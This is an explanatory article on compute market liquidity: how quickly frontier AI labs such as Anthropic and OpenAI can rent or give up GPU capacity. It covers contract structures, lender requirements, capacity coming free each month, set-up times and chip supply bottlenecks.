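# Compute market liquidity: how quickly AI developers can obtain additional GPU capacity

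## What it means to buy computing capacity quickly

Compute market liquidity is how easily a company that trains or runs AI models can get or give up computing power at short notice without paying far above the usual price. The computing power comes from GPUs, the processors that most AI models run on. Here, "GPU" also covers rival AI chips such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, except where the difference matters. Most "frontier labs", the companies that train the most capable models, rent the bulk of their GPUs under contracts signed months or years ahead.

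Demand for compute can grow faster than a lab's supply of chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its stock of chips will probably take the whole year to grow by a similar factor. People in the industry often say that a lab can buy the extra capacity it needs in "one to two months", which may be right for some purchases and badly wrong for others.

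Nobody can "buy a gigawatt of compute and have it delivered next week", Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in an interview that Sozai transcribed as *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Rao said that a lab that buys too much compute goes out of business, while one that buys too little cannot serve its customers and falls behind its rivals. Anthropic therefore commits early, and by November 2026 its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

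### What a lab rents, and how to count it

To be useful, a GPU needs a server, a fast network connection to other GPUs, storage for data and models, and a building with enough electricity and cooling. A typical rental includes all of this. Axios explains in *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* that when Anthropic or OpenAI signs with a cloud company, it buys reserved GPU capacity, network bandwidth and storage, while someone else handles the real estate.

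A lab can also lease chips and data centers separately. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes an Anthropic project with one set of leases for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and another for five data centers, which Anthropic leases through the cloud company Fluidstack. Different lenders finance the chips and the data centers. A lab that rents this way has to wait until both are ready.

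Small renters measure capacity in GPU-hours (one GPU used for one hour). Large deals involve so many chips of so many types that the parties measure capacity in electric power instead, in megawatts or gigawatts. Epoch AI converts power into chips using the "H100-equivalent", which rates every chip by its peak speed relative to the H100, an Nvidia GPU that has become the industry's standard of comparison. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity for three consecutive years, so its fleet shows the conversion best. The last column below divides Epoch AI's chip estimates by OpenAI's power figures.

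| End of year | OpenAI's capacity (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | about 670,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million | about 890,000 |

The number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt rises over time because newer chips do more work per watt. A figure of 900,000 is good enough for rough estimates for the start of 2026, though it is probably too low for the chips labs are installing now.

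Anthropic's fleet is harder to estimate. OpenAI, a competitor, guessed in an internal memo that it was 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds this plausible because one Indiana campus held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, which also rented a good deal elsewhere, so a total of a million or more seems likely. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave similar figures on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He put OpenAI at 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and Anthropic somewhat lower, with each exceeding 5 by the end of the year. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each, but these may not be independent of Patel's figures, since his firm produces such forecasts.

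Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. The other chips already have owners and tenants.

### Who rents to whom

The hyperscalers, a few giant cloud companies, rent out the most computing capacity. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even for capacity it leaves idle. OpenAI rents from Microsoft and now also from Google and Amazon.

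Neoclouds, the tier below the hyperscalers, are younger companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. One of them, CoreWeave, supplies both Anthropic and Meta. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists up to $86 billion of Anthropic commitments to two others, Nscale and Lambda.

Labs also rent from each other. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a direct competitor that is now part of SpaceX. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to a SpaceX stock market filing quoted in Willison (2026). It also covers part of a second site, Colossus 2.

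Anthropic, by contrast, owns very little of its computing capacity. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing capacity to AI labs, but they also sell AI products of their own. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A surge in demand for AI is likely to reach the labs and their suppliers at about the same time, so a lab may find its suppliers short of chips just when it needs more.

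Little capacity stands empty because most compute has a tenant before it is built. Patel said that an ordinary cloud company finds a customer, gets a signed commitment, and borrows against it to buy chips. The exceptions are companies rich enough to build first and decide later how to use the capacity. Patel named SpaceX and Meta as examples, and a company of this kind had Colossus to rent out.

### Three uses for the same chips

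A lab splits its running capacity among three competing uses. Researchers train new models and test ideas for later ones. Staff across the company use the lab's models in their own work, largely to speed up that research. The lab also runs finished models to answer customers' requests, a process called inference. Anthropic has held daily meetings to divide its compute among the three, according to the episode notes for Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026).

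Patel estimates that a leading lab uses 50% of its computing capacity for research, 10% for developing the models it will release, and 40% for inference. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it devotes a smaller share to serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts that share at less than a third of the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026. The two figures need not conflict, because Patel divides up capacity and Downing divides up spending. By either measure, more than half of compute goes to work that no customer pays for directly.

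A lab's nearest source of extra inference capacity is its own research compute, which it can reassign without signing a new contract. Rao said that Anthropic can shift chips between uses on fairly short notice. But the company reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development, even when customers suffer for it. Rao also said that the compute Anthropic's employees use could bring in billions of dollars of revenue, and that the company chooses to leave it with them.

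### Eight GPUs tonight, or 100,000 in one cluster

A ten-person firm that wants eight GPUs tonight, to adapt an open model to its own documents, needs only one server. It can rent that server by the hour from almost any provider in almost any city and stop in the morning. The consultancy BCG gives a rental rate of $2.64 an hour for an H100 in April 2026. At that rate, ten hours on eight H100s would cost about $211. Amazon has sold time on its spare machines at short notice since 2009, and a newer company, SF Compute, runs a marketplace for GPU clusters where buyers can also resell.

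A lab that wants 100,000 GPUs in one cluster needs a single site with about 110 megawatts of power, the network already in place, and no other tenant. A cluster is a group of GPUs connected by a fast network so that they can work on a single job. The chips constantly exchange partial results during training, so 12,500 servers scattered over fifty data centers would be nearly useless, however cheap they were. At the same hourly rate, the cluster would cost $2.3 billion a year.

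Orders of this size are normal for frontier AI developers. Patel estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model needed just under 200 megawatts for about two months of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. That much power corresponds to as many as 180,000 H100-equivalents.

Inference has looser hardware requirements than training. Each copy of a model runs on one server or a few racks, so a lab can put copies in many places and send each request wherever there is room. A lab that is short of capacity for customers can therefore use small, scattered blocks of GPUs that its training team would turn down. This is one reason there is no single figure for how long it takes to get more compute.

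### Four measures of liquidity

The question becomes answerable once it is split into four quantities.

1. How soon the capacity arrives. The acquisition lag runs from the decision to obtain more capacity to the first useful work on it. Signing the contract does not stop this clock, and neither does the delivery of the chips.
2. How much a buyer can get within that time, and in clusters of what size.
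3. The premium over what the same capacity would have cost if the buyer had committed early. Anthropic took $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that it "currently costs significantly more" than comparable multi-year capacity, in a passage that Cape Fear Advisors (2026) quote in *Anthropic, Amended*.
4. How easily the buyer can give the capacity up again. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice once an initial period is over. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft have no such door.

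A buyer can usually trade off speed, quantity, price and exit terms against one another. Paying more may shorten the wait, and so may accepting ten small clusters instead of one large one. A provider with chips ready next week may rent them only to a customer who signs for three years. "Extra compute takes a month" is therefore nearly meaningless without the quantity, price and exit terms.

GPU capacity also tends to be hard to give up when it is easy to buy. During a glut, a lab can get as many GPUs as it likes but cannot find anyone to take the ones it doesn't want, whereas during a shortage it could probably find a taker but cannot get more GPUs for itself. BCG notes that a company with unused reservations currently has little way to recover the money, apart from selling the capacity back to its supplier.

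### Why GPU-hours trade badly

Ordinary shares in a company are identical, so an exchange can match a buyer with any seller instantly. Crude oil is less uniform because it varies in sulfur content, thickness and origin. BCG explains that oil traders handle these differences by pricing all crude against a few benchmarks and shipping barrels to wherever they sell for more. As a result, a barrel in Houston costs within a few dollars of a barrel in Rotterdam.

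GPU capacity varies in more ways than crude oil does, and the variations are harder to price. Patel says current chips deliver three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation. Two identical chips can also differ in value because one has a better network connection, or a provider with fewer breakdowns and quicker setup. Location matters too, because moving large amounts of data costs money and some services must respond quickly, so a GPU in Frankfurt is a poor substitute for one in Virginia. BCG considers electricity a closer comparison in this respect, since power is also regional. But a grid can carry power to a region where the price is high, and there is no equivalent for most computing work.

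Software narrows the choice further. Code tuned for Nvidia's chips must be adapted to run on Google's or Amazon's. Anthropic spent years getting its work to run on all three, and Rao said it now uses them interchangeably. The market is wider for Anthropic than for a lab that can use only Nvidia chips, so liquidity depends partly on the buyer.

Security has a similar effect. To run a model on rented machines, a lab has to copy over the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained system. These are what a thief would most want to steal. An anonymous marketplace seller may suit the ten-person firm, but a frontier lab has to inspect the premises before using a seller's machines.

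Unlike oil, GPU-hours also cannot be stored. Any hour a GPU sits idle is lost, so a lab cannot save up GPU-hours in March for a product launch in June. It can hold spare chips and pay for them around the clock, or it can postpone less urgent work, such as overnight batch jobs or experiments that can wait a week.

Whether a lab can meet a jump in customer usage by postponing its own work depends on the size of the jump. Suppose a lab has 5 gigawatts and uses 40% of that, or 2 gigawatts, for customers. If usage rises by a tenth and nothing else changes, the lab needs another 200 megawatts. That is roughly what the Mythos pre-training run took, so the lab could free up enough by delaying one such run. If usage doubles, it needs 2 more gigawatts, which is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or six data centers the size of Colossus 1. Taking all of that from research and staff would leave them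 with a third of their previous capacity.

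## How much capacity is free to rent at any moment

When a lab cannot meet a jump in usage by diverting its own research compute, it has to rent more. A GPU becomes available to rent when a customer's contract ends, when a provider switches on a new machine that nobody has reserved, or when a customer sublets. How often GPUs become available depends mainly on how long existing contracts run.

### Contracts by length

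SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) sorts rentals by length, roughly as in the table below. SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, arranges some rentals and surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers, so it hears about deals that never become public.

| Contract length | Main buyers | Main sellers | Typical size | Prepayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under three months, including on-demand and spot | Small firms and anyone with a short job | Specialists such as Runpod and Lambda, plus other providers' leftovers | From a single server up | Usually none |
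| Three months to about three years | AI startups, smaller labs, other companies | Mostly neoclouds | Dozens of GPUs to a few megawatts | About 25%, sometimes far more |
| Four to five years | Frontier labs, often through a hyperscaler | Large neoclouds and hyperscalers | 50 to 100 megawatts or more | Rarely above 20% until 2026 |

Providers rent out "on-demand" GPUs by the hour at a posted price, and the customer can stop renting at any time. "Spot" GPUs are spare machines that providers rent out at a changing price and can take back at short notice.

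A long-term contract for 50 megawatts covers about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The AI lab renting them usually helps design the cluster and takes it as "bare metal", meaning machines without the provider's software. These deals make up a very large share of what neoclouds rent out. Labs also sign shorter contracts to supplement their big clusters, which puts them in competition with startups for the same chips.

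The prepayment is the share of the contract's value that a customer pays before using anything. A one-year contract for 64 H100s at BCG's April 2026 rate of $2.64 per GPU-hour costs about $1.5 million, so a 25% prepayment is about $370,000. By July, only a few neoclouds still seemed to offer one-year rentals, and some of those wanted the full price up front (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026, *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*).

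CoreWeave said on a November call that customers had prepaid on 70% of its 2026 deals, sometimes for the whole contract, as quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (2026). It expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits within three months. More than $3 billion of that related to equipment that was already running, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). Those customers had no construction to fund, so they were presumably paying to secure the machines.

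### Why on-demand GPUs sell out before the price moves

A provider of on-demand GPUs sets an hourly price and often leaves it unchanged for months, while the share of its machines in use changes. A provider with too many idle machines will eventually cut its price, and one with none left will raise it once it believes customers will keep paying.

Demand can therefore rise a lot without affecting the price. Suppose a provider has 1,000 GPUs at $2.60 an hour and customers are using 700. The remaining 300 also rent for $2.60. Once those are taken, new customers can't rent any, even if they would pay double.

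On-demand H100s sold out in early 2026 without the posted price rising first. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows an on-demand range of $2.20 to $3.00 an hour in every month from October 2025 to January 2026, then "Sold Out" for February, March and April. One-year contract rates, which buyers and sellers negotiate deal by deal, rose over those months, but a lab watching only the posted on-demand price would have had no warning. SemiAnalysis considers utilization, here the share of on-demand GPUs that customers are renting, a better gauge of demand than price.

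Existing tenants have a large advantage in a sold-out market because they can keep a GPU by continuing to rent it. In early 2026 they kept renting even after providers raised prices. A GPU rented by the hour can therefore stay with one customer for months, and it is no more available to new customers than one on a yearly contract.

Spot prices respond to demand, and customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for Amazon's spot B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Someone willing to pay enough could probably still get a few. But Amazon may reclaim spot machines, so a lab can hardly promise its customers a service that runs on them.

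### How many GPUs come free each month

The flow of free capacity has three sources, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of its size:

**GPUs free per month = the sum over contract classes of [(GPUs in the class ÷ contract length in months) × share not renewed] + new GPUs without a tenant + sublets**

If contract end dates are evenly spread, the division gives the roll-off, which is the number of GPUs whose contracts end in a month. The example below uses invented figures and assumes a market of a million GPUs in which tenants renew 80% of expiring contracts.

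| Contract length | GPUs | Contracts ending each month | Free after renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 900,000 | 18,750 | 3,750 |
| One year | 80,000 | 6,667 | 1,333 |
| Total | 980,000 | about 25,400 | about 5,100 |

The other 20,000 GPUs are rented on demand. The formula works poorly for these because their contracts effectively end every hour. It is easier to count the unrented ones, and in a sold-out market there are almost none.

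About half of one percent of the GPUs come free in a month. If those are all H100s, they need less than 6 megawatts of power, while Anthropic's Mythos run needed nearly 200. The one-year contracts cover only 8% of the GPUs but account for about a quarter of those that come free.

The result depends heavily on the renewal rate, and 80% is a guess. At 95%, the monthly flow falls to about 1,300 GPUs, and at 60% it rises to about 10,200. The true rate was probably high during the early-2026 shortage, since SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs were renewing their old H100 and H200 clusters, in some cases for four more years. Longer renewals also reduce the later flow. If all 80,000 of the one-year GPUs in the example moved to four-year terms, the number coming off contract each month would drop from 6,667 to 1,667.

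Assuming evenly spread end dates also overstates free capacity in a fast-growing market. If the volume of new contracts has doubled every year, the four-year contracts ending this month were signed when that volume was a sixteenth of today's. The number of GPUs coming off four-year contracts then falls from 18,750 a month to about 3,500, and the total free after renewals falls from 5,100 to about 1,600.

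CoreWeave has grown faster than that, more than tripling its running capacity in the year to June 2026. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Nitin Agrawal, said the capacity coming up for renewal over the next few years was "a very limited part of our fleet." Not all of that will reach the rental market, because the company also wants to use GPUs that come off contract to sell inference itself.

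New machines can supply much more free capacity than expiring contracts. A million-GPU market that doubles in a year adds nearly 60,000 GPUs in the next month. If a tenth of them are unrented, that is about 6,000 free GPUs, almost four times as many as expiring contracts supply at the same growth rate.

In early 2026 this source offered almost no free capacity. SemiAnalysis found that buyers had already reserved everything due to come online before August or September. Server makers had also raised prices sharply as memory chips grew more expensive, and some operators responded by delaying or abandoning new clusters.

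Patel was a little less categorical that spring in a podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He said that many neoclouds and some hyperscalers were still building capacity they had not sold, and that others had set aside machines for internal projects and might decide to rent them out. Both accounts can be true if the unsold capacity was due to come online later that year.

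In the spring, sublets were rare enough that SemiAnalysis reported them as a curiosity. By early December, brokers were describing startups quietly trying to sublet capacity, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

### Why lenders want five-year contracts

Patel estimates that more than 98% of CoreWeave's compute is under contracts longer than three years, and the company refers to "a typical five year contract". Patel says that other neoclouds tended to sign shorter contracts, so they have more older chips coming free, but that long contracts still cover much more of the market than short ones.

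Providers prefer long-term contracts because they typically borrow 70 to 80% of the cost of their GPUs, and few lenders will finance a cluster for short-term rental. Short rentals should pay better. In a financial model by Nishball and colleagues, a neocloud that rents out GB300s one year at a time earns an annual return of up to 40.7% on the project, while SemiAnalysis puts the return on most long-term deals in the teens.

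Lenders usually judge whether a cluster will bring in enough cash to repay its loan by using the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash a project generates in a period divided by the interest and principal due in that period. In deals that Nvidia guarantees, banks ask for a ratio of at least 1.3. At that ratio, a cluster that generates $130 million a year in cash can support up to $100 million a year in loan payments.

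With a five-year "take-or-pay" contract, which requires the tenant to pay whether or not it uses the GPUs, the lender can calculate this ratio for all five years in advance. With a one-year contract, the lender can calculate it only for the first year and has to guess what an aging chip will rent for in the other four. The GPUs themselves are weak collateral because they may lose value quickly. Lenders therefore treat the rental contract as the real security, as Burch and Margulies (2026) explain in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom*.

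The contract is worth only as much as the customer's promise to pay, so lenders focus on the customer rather than the neocloud. Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026) describes a loan that covers 90% of the cost for contracts reportedly with Microsoft and 75% for contracts reportedly with OpenAI.

CoreWeave paid 5.9% interest on part of a loan that relied on Meta's commitment, while its unsecured five-year bonds yielded about 10%. A neocloud that wants to rent to many customers on short terms has to borrow at roughly the higher rate. In the Nishball model, that cuts the neocloud's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

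Frontier labs, by contrast, will sign for five years, but lenders doubt that such young companies can be relied on for that long. A hyperscaler often solves this by renting the cluster and subletting it to the lab for a share of the revenue. The lender then depends on the hyperscaler's credit.

A supplier can also guarantee the debt that finances computing capacity. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion against Anthropic's five-year lease of Google's TPU systems, and the chip company Broadcom guaranteed most of that debt. Epoch AI reports that the largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest and the unguaranteed portion pays 8.5%. The guarantee explains only some of that gap, because the investors without it are also repaid last.

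Because of these lending rules, customers rent most compute before it is built, so little of it is free at short notice. New neoclouds struggle to add to the supply because many customers will not commit until they have seen the chips installed in a building.

Lenders have become a little more willing to finance GPUs for longer than customers have contracted to rent them. In August 2026, CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years against contracts that average only three (Global Data Center Hub, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, 2026). For the loan's last two years, the lenders are betting that another customer will rent the GPUs. They charged one percentage point more than on a May loan that had the same credit ratings but was backed by contracts as long as the debt.

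Global Data Center Hub interprets the extra point as the price of that bet. That may be an overestimate, because the loan was priced during what Agrawal called one of the most dislocated weeks of the year for credit.

Nvidia is trying to loosen the rules further. It has started promising to rent neoclouds' GPUs at prices agreed in advance if they cannot find other customers. These guarantees typically last six years. In return, Nvidia takes a share of any rent above the guaranteed price. In one example from Nishball and colleagues, a neocloud with a guaranteed price of $3.68 an hour charges $6.75 and gives Nvidia $1.23 of the difference. One aim is to make more contracts of under a year available.

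But the old arrangement is still popular. In early December CoreWeave set terms on a six-year, $4.3 billion loan for equipment to serve Meta, and investors had offered more than $8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026).

### A search for 64 GPUs

In early 2026, SemiAnalysis looked for 64 Nvidia Hopper GPUs (H100s or H200s) to rent. This is eight servers, a tiny order for a frontier lab. Half the providers it asked were sold out, and most said they had no Hopper GPUs coming off contract. By March, H100s, H200s and B200s were nearly impossible to rent for any length of time.

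The search was informal, and SemiAnalysis does not say how many providers it asked. It also makes money from helping people find GPUs. Still, its account fits what providers said. In August, CoreWeave reported that its near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" and that several customers wanted each GPU it brought online. *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a SemiAnalysis review of GPU clouds, stated in late September that "GPU supply has gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026).

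Compute brokers told Burch and Margulies that demand exceeded supply by 50 to 1. This ratio probably far overstates how many GPUs people would rent, because a buyer who cannot find 64 GPUs may ask a dozen providers, and each may count the same request.

In late November, two months after the September report, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply." A few delayed projects or disappointed startups could account for such a quick reversal. In the million-GPU example, the difference between no free new GPUs and 6,000 a month is a tenth of the new deliveries, or 0.6% of all the GPUs in the market.

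The overhang probably does little to free the clusters that labs hold on five-year contracts, because those contracts have years left to run regardless of what happens to new rentals.

### Large clusters, small lots and who is served last

A total count of free GPUs also doesn't show how the market is divided by size. Burch and Margulies argue that even "bare metal" is many separate markets, because clusters differ in size, networking, chip model and manufacturer.

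Some of the quickest capacity to install is too small and scattered for training a frontier model. A waste-to-energy plant might have 2 megawatts to spare, enough for roughly 1,000 GB300s. Large providers leave sites like this to small operators because the capacity doesn't justify the overhead. A lab would need about 55 such sites to match the 110-megawatt cluster described earlier.

The division also limits small buyers. Some of the largest neoclouds no longer rent out single servers, according to SemiAnalysis. In March 2026, a company running tens of thousands of GPUs could therefore have turned away a ten-person firm that wanted eight that night.

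A provider could divide a large cluster among small customers, but it has little reason to do so while a single customer will take all of it for five years. Some large neoclouds that run short of capacity resell that of smaller ones under their own name. Burch and Margulies doubt this will last once the large companies have built enough capacity of their own.

When several customers want the same GPUs, the provider chooses among them. CoreWeave says it favors strategically important work, new customers, long-standing relationships and good returns. In practice, a customer's size and credit matter a lot. A seed-stage startup that can pay this year's rent may still lose the GPUs to a Fortune 500 company, because a contract with the larger company helps the provider borrow.

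Small buyers with weak credit end up renting from small neoclouds, which charge more partly because they borrow at 11% or above, compared with about 9% for established neoclouds.

Even well-funded startups have trouble renting a large cluster for a short time. Many want short rentals because they hope to raise more money soon and rent again. Nishball and colleagues find that these startups often have to prepay more or sign for longer than they would like. They may also have to accept fewer GPUs, a different chip model, or a much later start date.

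Companies that run open models for other businesses may be the last to get capacity. They refuse to sign contracts longer than a year and would rather go without compute than take that risk.

Providers give a frontier lab priority over all of these buyers when it wants a five-year contract. Its advantage is much smaller when it needs capacity for a surge in usage that may last only three months. Providers with large clusters want long commitments, and much of the capacity available on short terms comes in small lots. The lab can run some of its inference on these small lots, or sign a contract that may last years longer than the surge.

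## How long it takes from request to running chips

Once a lab finds a provider with GPUs to rent, the two sides agree on terms, and the provider assesses whether the lab can pay. Then the previous tenant moves out, or the provider installs new machines. Technicians connect and test the cluster. The lab checks the site's security, copies in its data and model weights, and adapts its software if it hasn't used that kind of chip before.

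Companies that announce large deals sometimes say when the capacity will arrive, but they seldom say how long each step took. The best records cover credit, installation and construction, probably because delays in these steps are big enough to matter to investors.

### Finding a seller and agreeing terms

Rao said in the interview Sozai transcribed that Anthropic looks for near-term compute "wherever we can get it". It judges each offer on price, duration, location and chip type, and on how efficiently its models would run there. Sometimes it decides it couldn't use the chips productively.

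A buyer with particular technical needs has fewer sellers to choose from. Iambic Therapeutics, a drug-discovery company, needed InfiniBand, a fast type of network for linking GPU servers. In Sacra's *Lambda customer at Iambic Therapeutics on GPU infrastructure choices*, the customer recalls that Amazon couldn't provide the connection quality the company wanted at the time. Iambic could sign a contract only because CoreWeave and Lambda, which hadn't planned to offer it either, were willing to work out a price.

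Doubts about whether a buyer can pay can delay a deal for longer than the search for capacity does. According to Dylan Patel, cloud companies refused to sign new deals with OpenAI for about four months because they thought it didn't have the money, and changed their minds after it raised more.

Financing a new project can also take months. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure in November 2025, and Epoch AI reports that much of the debt was arranged in early 2026. Some of that borrowing may have overlapped with construction, so it didn't necessarily delay the chips by as many months.

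Even a lab with good credit may not get to choose its start date. SemiAnalysis found that during the 2026 shortage, providers could set contract start and end dates to suit their own inventory. Before late 2025, they competed to keep their machines busy.

### From signature to first useful work

If another customer is using the GPUs, the new customer has to wait for that contract to end. A lab that signs in March for a cluster whose current contract ends in August waits five months, however much it pays. The wait can be much shorter when the owner is using the machines. SpaceX's AI division used both Colossus sites and was training its next model at Colossus 2, which probably made it easier to hand over Colossus 1.

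New machines need racks, cables, cooling and network connections. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months after receiving hardware to start earning money from it. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI. Both periods cover installation, network set-up and testing.

CoreWeave's experience in the summer of 2026 fits the shorter figure. It brought more than 300 megawatts of power into use in June, and a large amount of the quarter's new power arrived very late, so CoreWeave said on its August call that it expected to put a significant amount of equipment to work early in the next quarter. This suggests that a provider can bring chips online quickly if it has the hardware ready when the power arrives.

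The machines then go through acceptance tests, in which the provider or the lab runs every GPU at full load, sends data across every network link, and replaces whatever breaks. These tests matter most for training, because a single failed GPU can interrupt a job that runs across the whole cluster. If each GPU failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would lose one about every 26 minutes. New hardware tends to fail more often than that at first.

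Faulty hardware disrupts inference less than training, since a broken server takes down only the copy of the model running on it. A lab can therefore start serving customers from one part of a cluster while technicians test the rest. When Anthropic announced its lease of Colossus 1, it expected to begin moving inference there within days and to have the full cluster in about a month, according to Particle News.

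The lab's security review can happen while the previous tenant is leaving or the provider is installing machines. The lab needs to know who can enter the building, who administers the servers, and whether an earlier user could have left malicious software on them. Labs don't normally publish how long this takes. The review should go faster with a provider whose other sites the lab already uses. It has to finish before the lab puts model weights on the servers.

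Copying a model's weights takes little time. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in 80 seconds. Training data can be far larger, and 10 petabytes would take a little over nine days on the same connection. A lab would normally start that transfer early, or send the part it needs first.

The software step varies most in how long it takes. A lab that already runs its models on the same chips may need only a little tuning, but moving to another company's chips can take years, as it did for Anthropic. Rao said that a year or two earlier, the company would have struggled to absorb a sudden batch of mixed chips, but that it could now put almost any type to work "very rapidly".

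The table below adds up these steps for a lab renting a cluster that another company is about to leave. The durations are invented.

| Step | Weeks | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a seller | 1 | At the start |
| Agreeing terms and credit | 2 | After finding a seller |
| Previous tenant leaving | 3 | After signing |
| Security review | 2 | While the tenant is leaving |
| Adapting software | 2 | While the tenant is leaving |
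| Network set-up | 1 | After the tenant has left |
| Acceptance tests | 1 | After network set-up |
| Copying data and weights | 1 | During the tests |

The steps would take 13 weeks if done one at a time, but they take eight because some of them overlap. Extra software engineers would not bring the date forward, because the lab has to wait for the tenant anyway.

The wait can be longer if the lab has never used this kind of chip, because it has to adapt its software first. If that takes 26 weeks from signing and the cluster is ready after eight weeks, the lab can't use the cluster until week 29 and pays rent on idle machines for the 21 weeks in between.

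### Minutes, weeks, quarters and years

How far along the hardware is makes the biggest difference to the total wait.

| What the lab obtains | Usual wait | What it is waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| A few on-demand servers | Minutes to days | A free machine |
| A cluster that already stands | Weeks to about two months | A contract, the previous tenant, tests |
| Chips on order or being installed | One to three quarters | Delivery, power, installation |
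| A new data center | One to two years or more | Construction, electricity, chips |

A customer with a cloud account can start an on-demand server within minutes if one is free. When on-demand GPUs sold out in early 2026, customers had no queue with a known wait time and could only keep checking or ask other providers.

A lab can sometimes add inference capacity without renting a cluster. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Patel pointed out that these companies can run the models on GPUs they already control and share the revenue with Anthropic. This should be one of the fastest ways to serve more customers because the software and security arrangements are already in place, but it depends on the cloud company having spare GPUs.

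At any moment, many AI chips have been sold but are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million of those were running, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. The remaining 4 to 8 million would have been two to five times OpenAI's whole fleet.

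Those one or two quarters are longer than the "weeks" CoreWeave needs for installation, partly because the two periods start at different points. Nvidia may record a sale when it ships a chip to a server maker, well before a cloud company receives the finished server.

Delays in data center construction can add another quarter to the wait. In November 2025, CoreWeave said that a data center developer had fallen behind schedule, pushing some expected revenue from the fourth quarter into the first. The affected customer accepted later delivery and a later end date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract (Fortune, 2025). This arrangement protects the provider better than the customer, because a lab that needs GPUs for a surge in December gains little from having them for a few extra months at the end of a long contract.

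CoreWeave also cut its planned capital spending for 2025 from at least $20 billion to between $12 billion and $14 billion. Patel said in the spring of 2026 that data center delays had in some cases also kept Nebius, Microsoft, Amazon and Google from delivering everything they had promised. Capacity may therefore arrive after the contractual start date, and a lab planning a product launch around that date should probably allow for a delay of a few months.

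### Why new chips and buildings take so long

A provider can deliver new GPUs in one to three quarters only if someone ordered the parts much earlier. A fresh order takes longer because several parts of the supply chain are already at capacity.

An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which a factory mounts beside the processor on a shared base in a process called advanced packaging. Roaming Pigs' *The GPU Shortage Aftermath*, a post on a personal site, puts the wait at 6 to 12 months for memory and more than 52 weeks for packaging. It also reports that manufacturers had sold all the memory they planned to make in 2026. The exact waits are somewhat uncertain, but SemiAnalysis independently describes severe memory shortages and steep price rises.

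The processors are scarce too. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the most advanced ones for Nvidia, Google and Amazon. According to Patel, who pieced the story together from data on chip orders and data centers, Google realized in late 2025 that it needed many more TPUs and asked TSMC to make them. TSMC offered perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026 and said the rest would have to wait until 2027. The details may be off, but if one of the world's richest companies had to wait more than a year for most of the extra chips it wanted, a smaller buyer is unlikely to do better.

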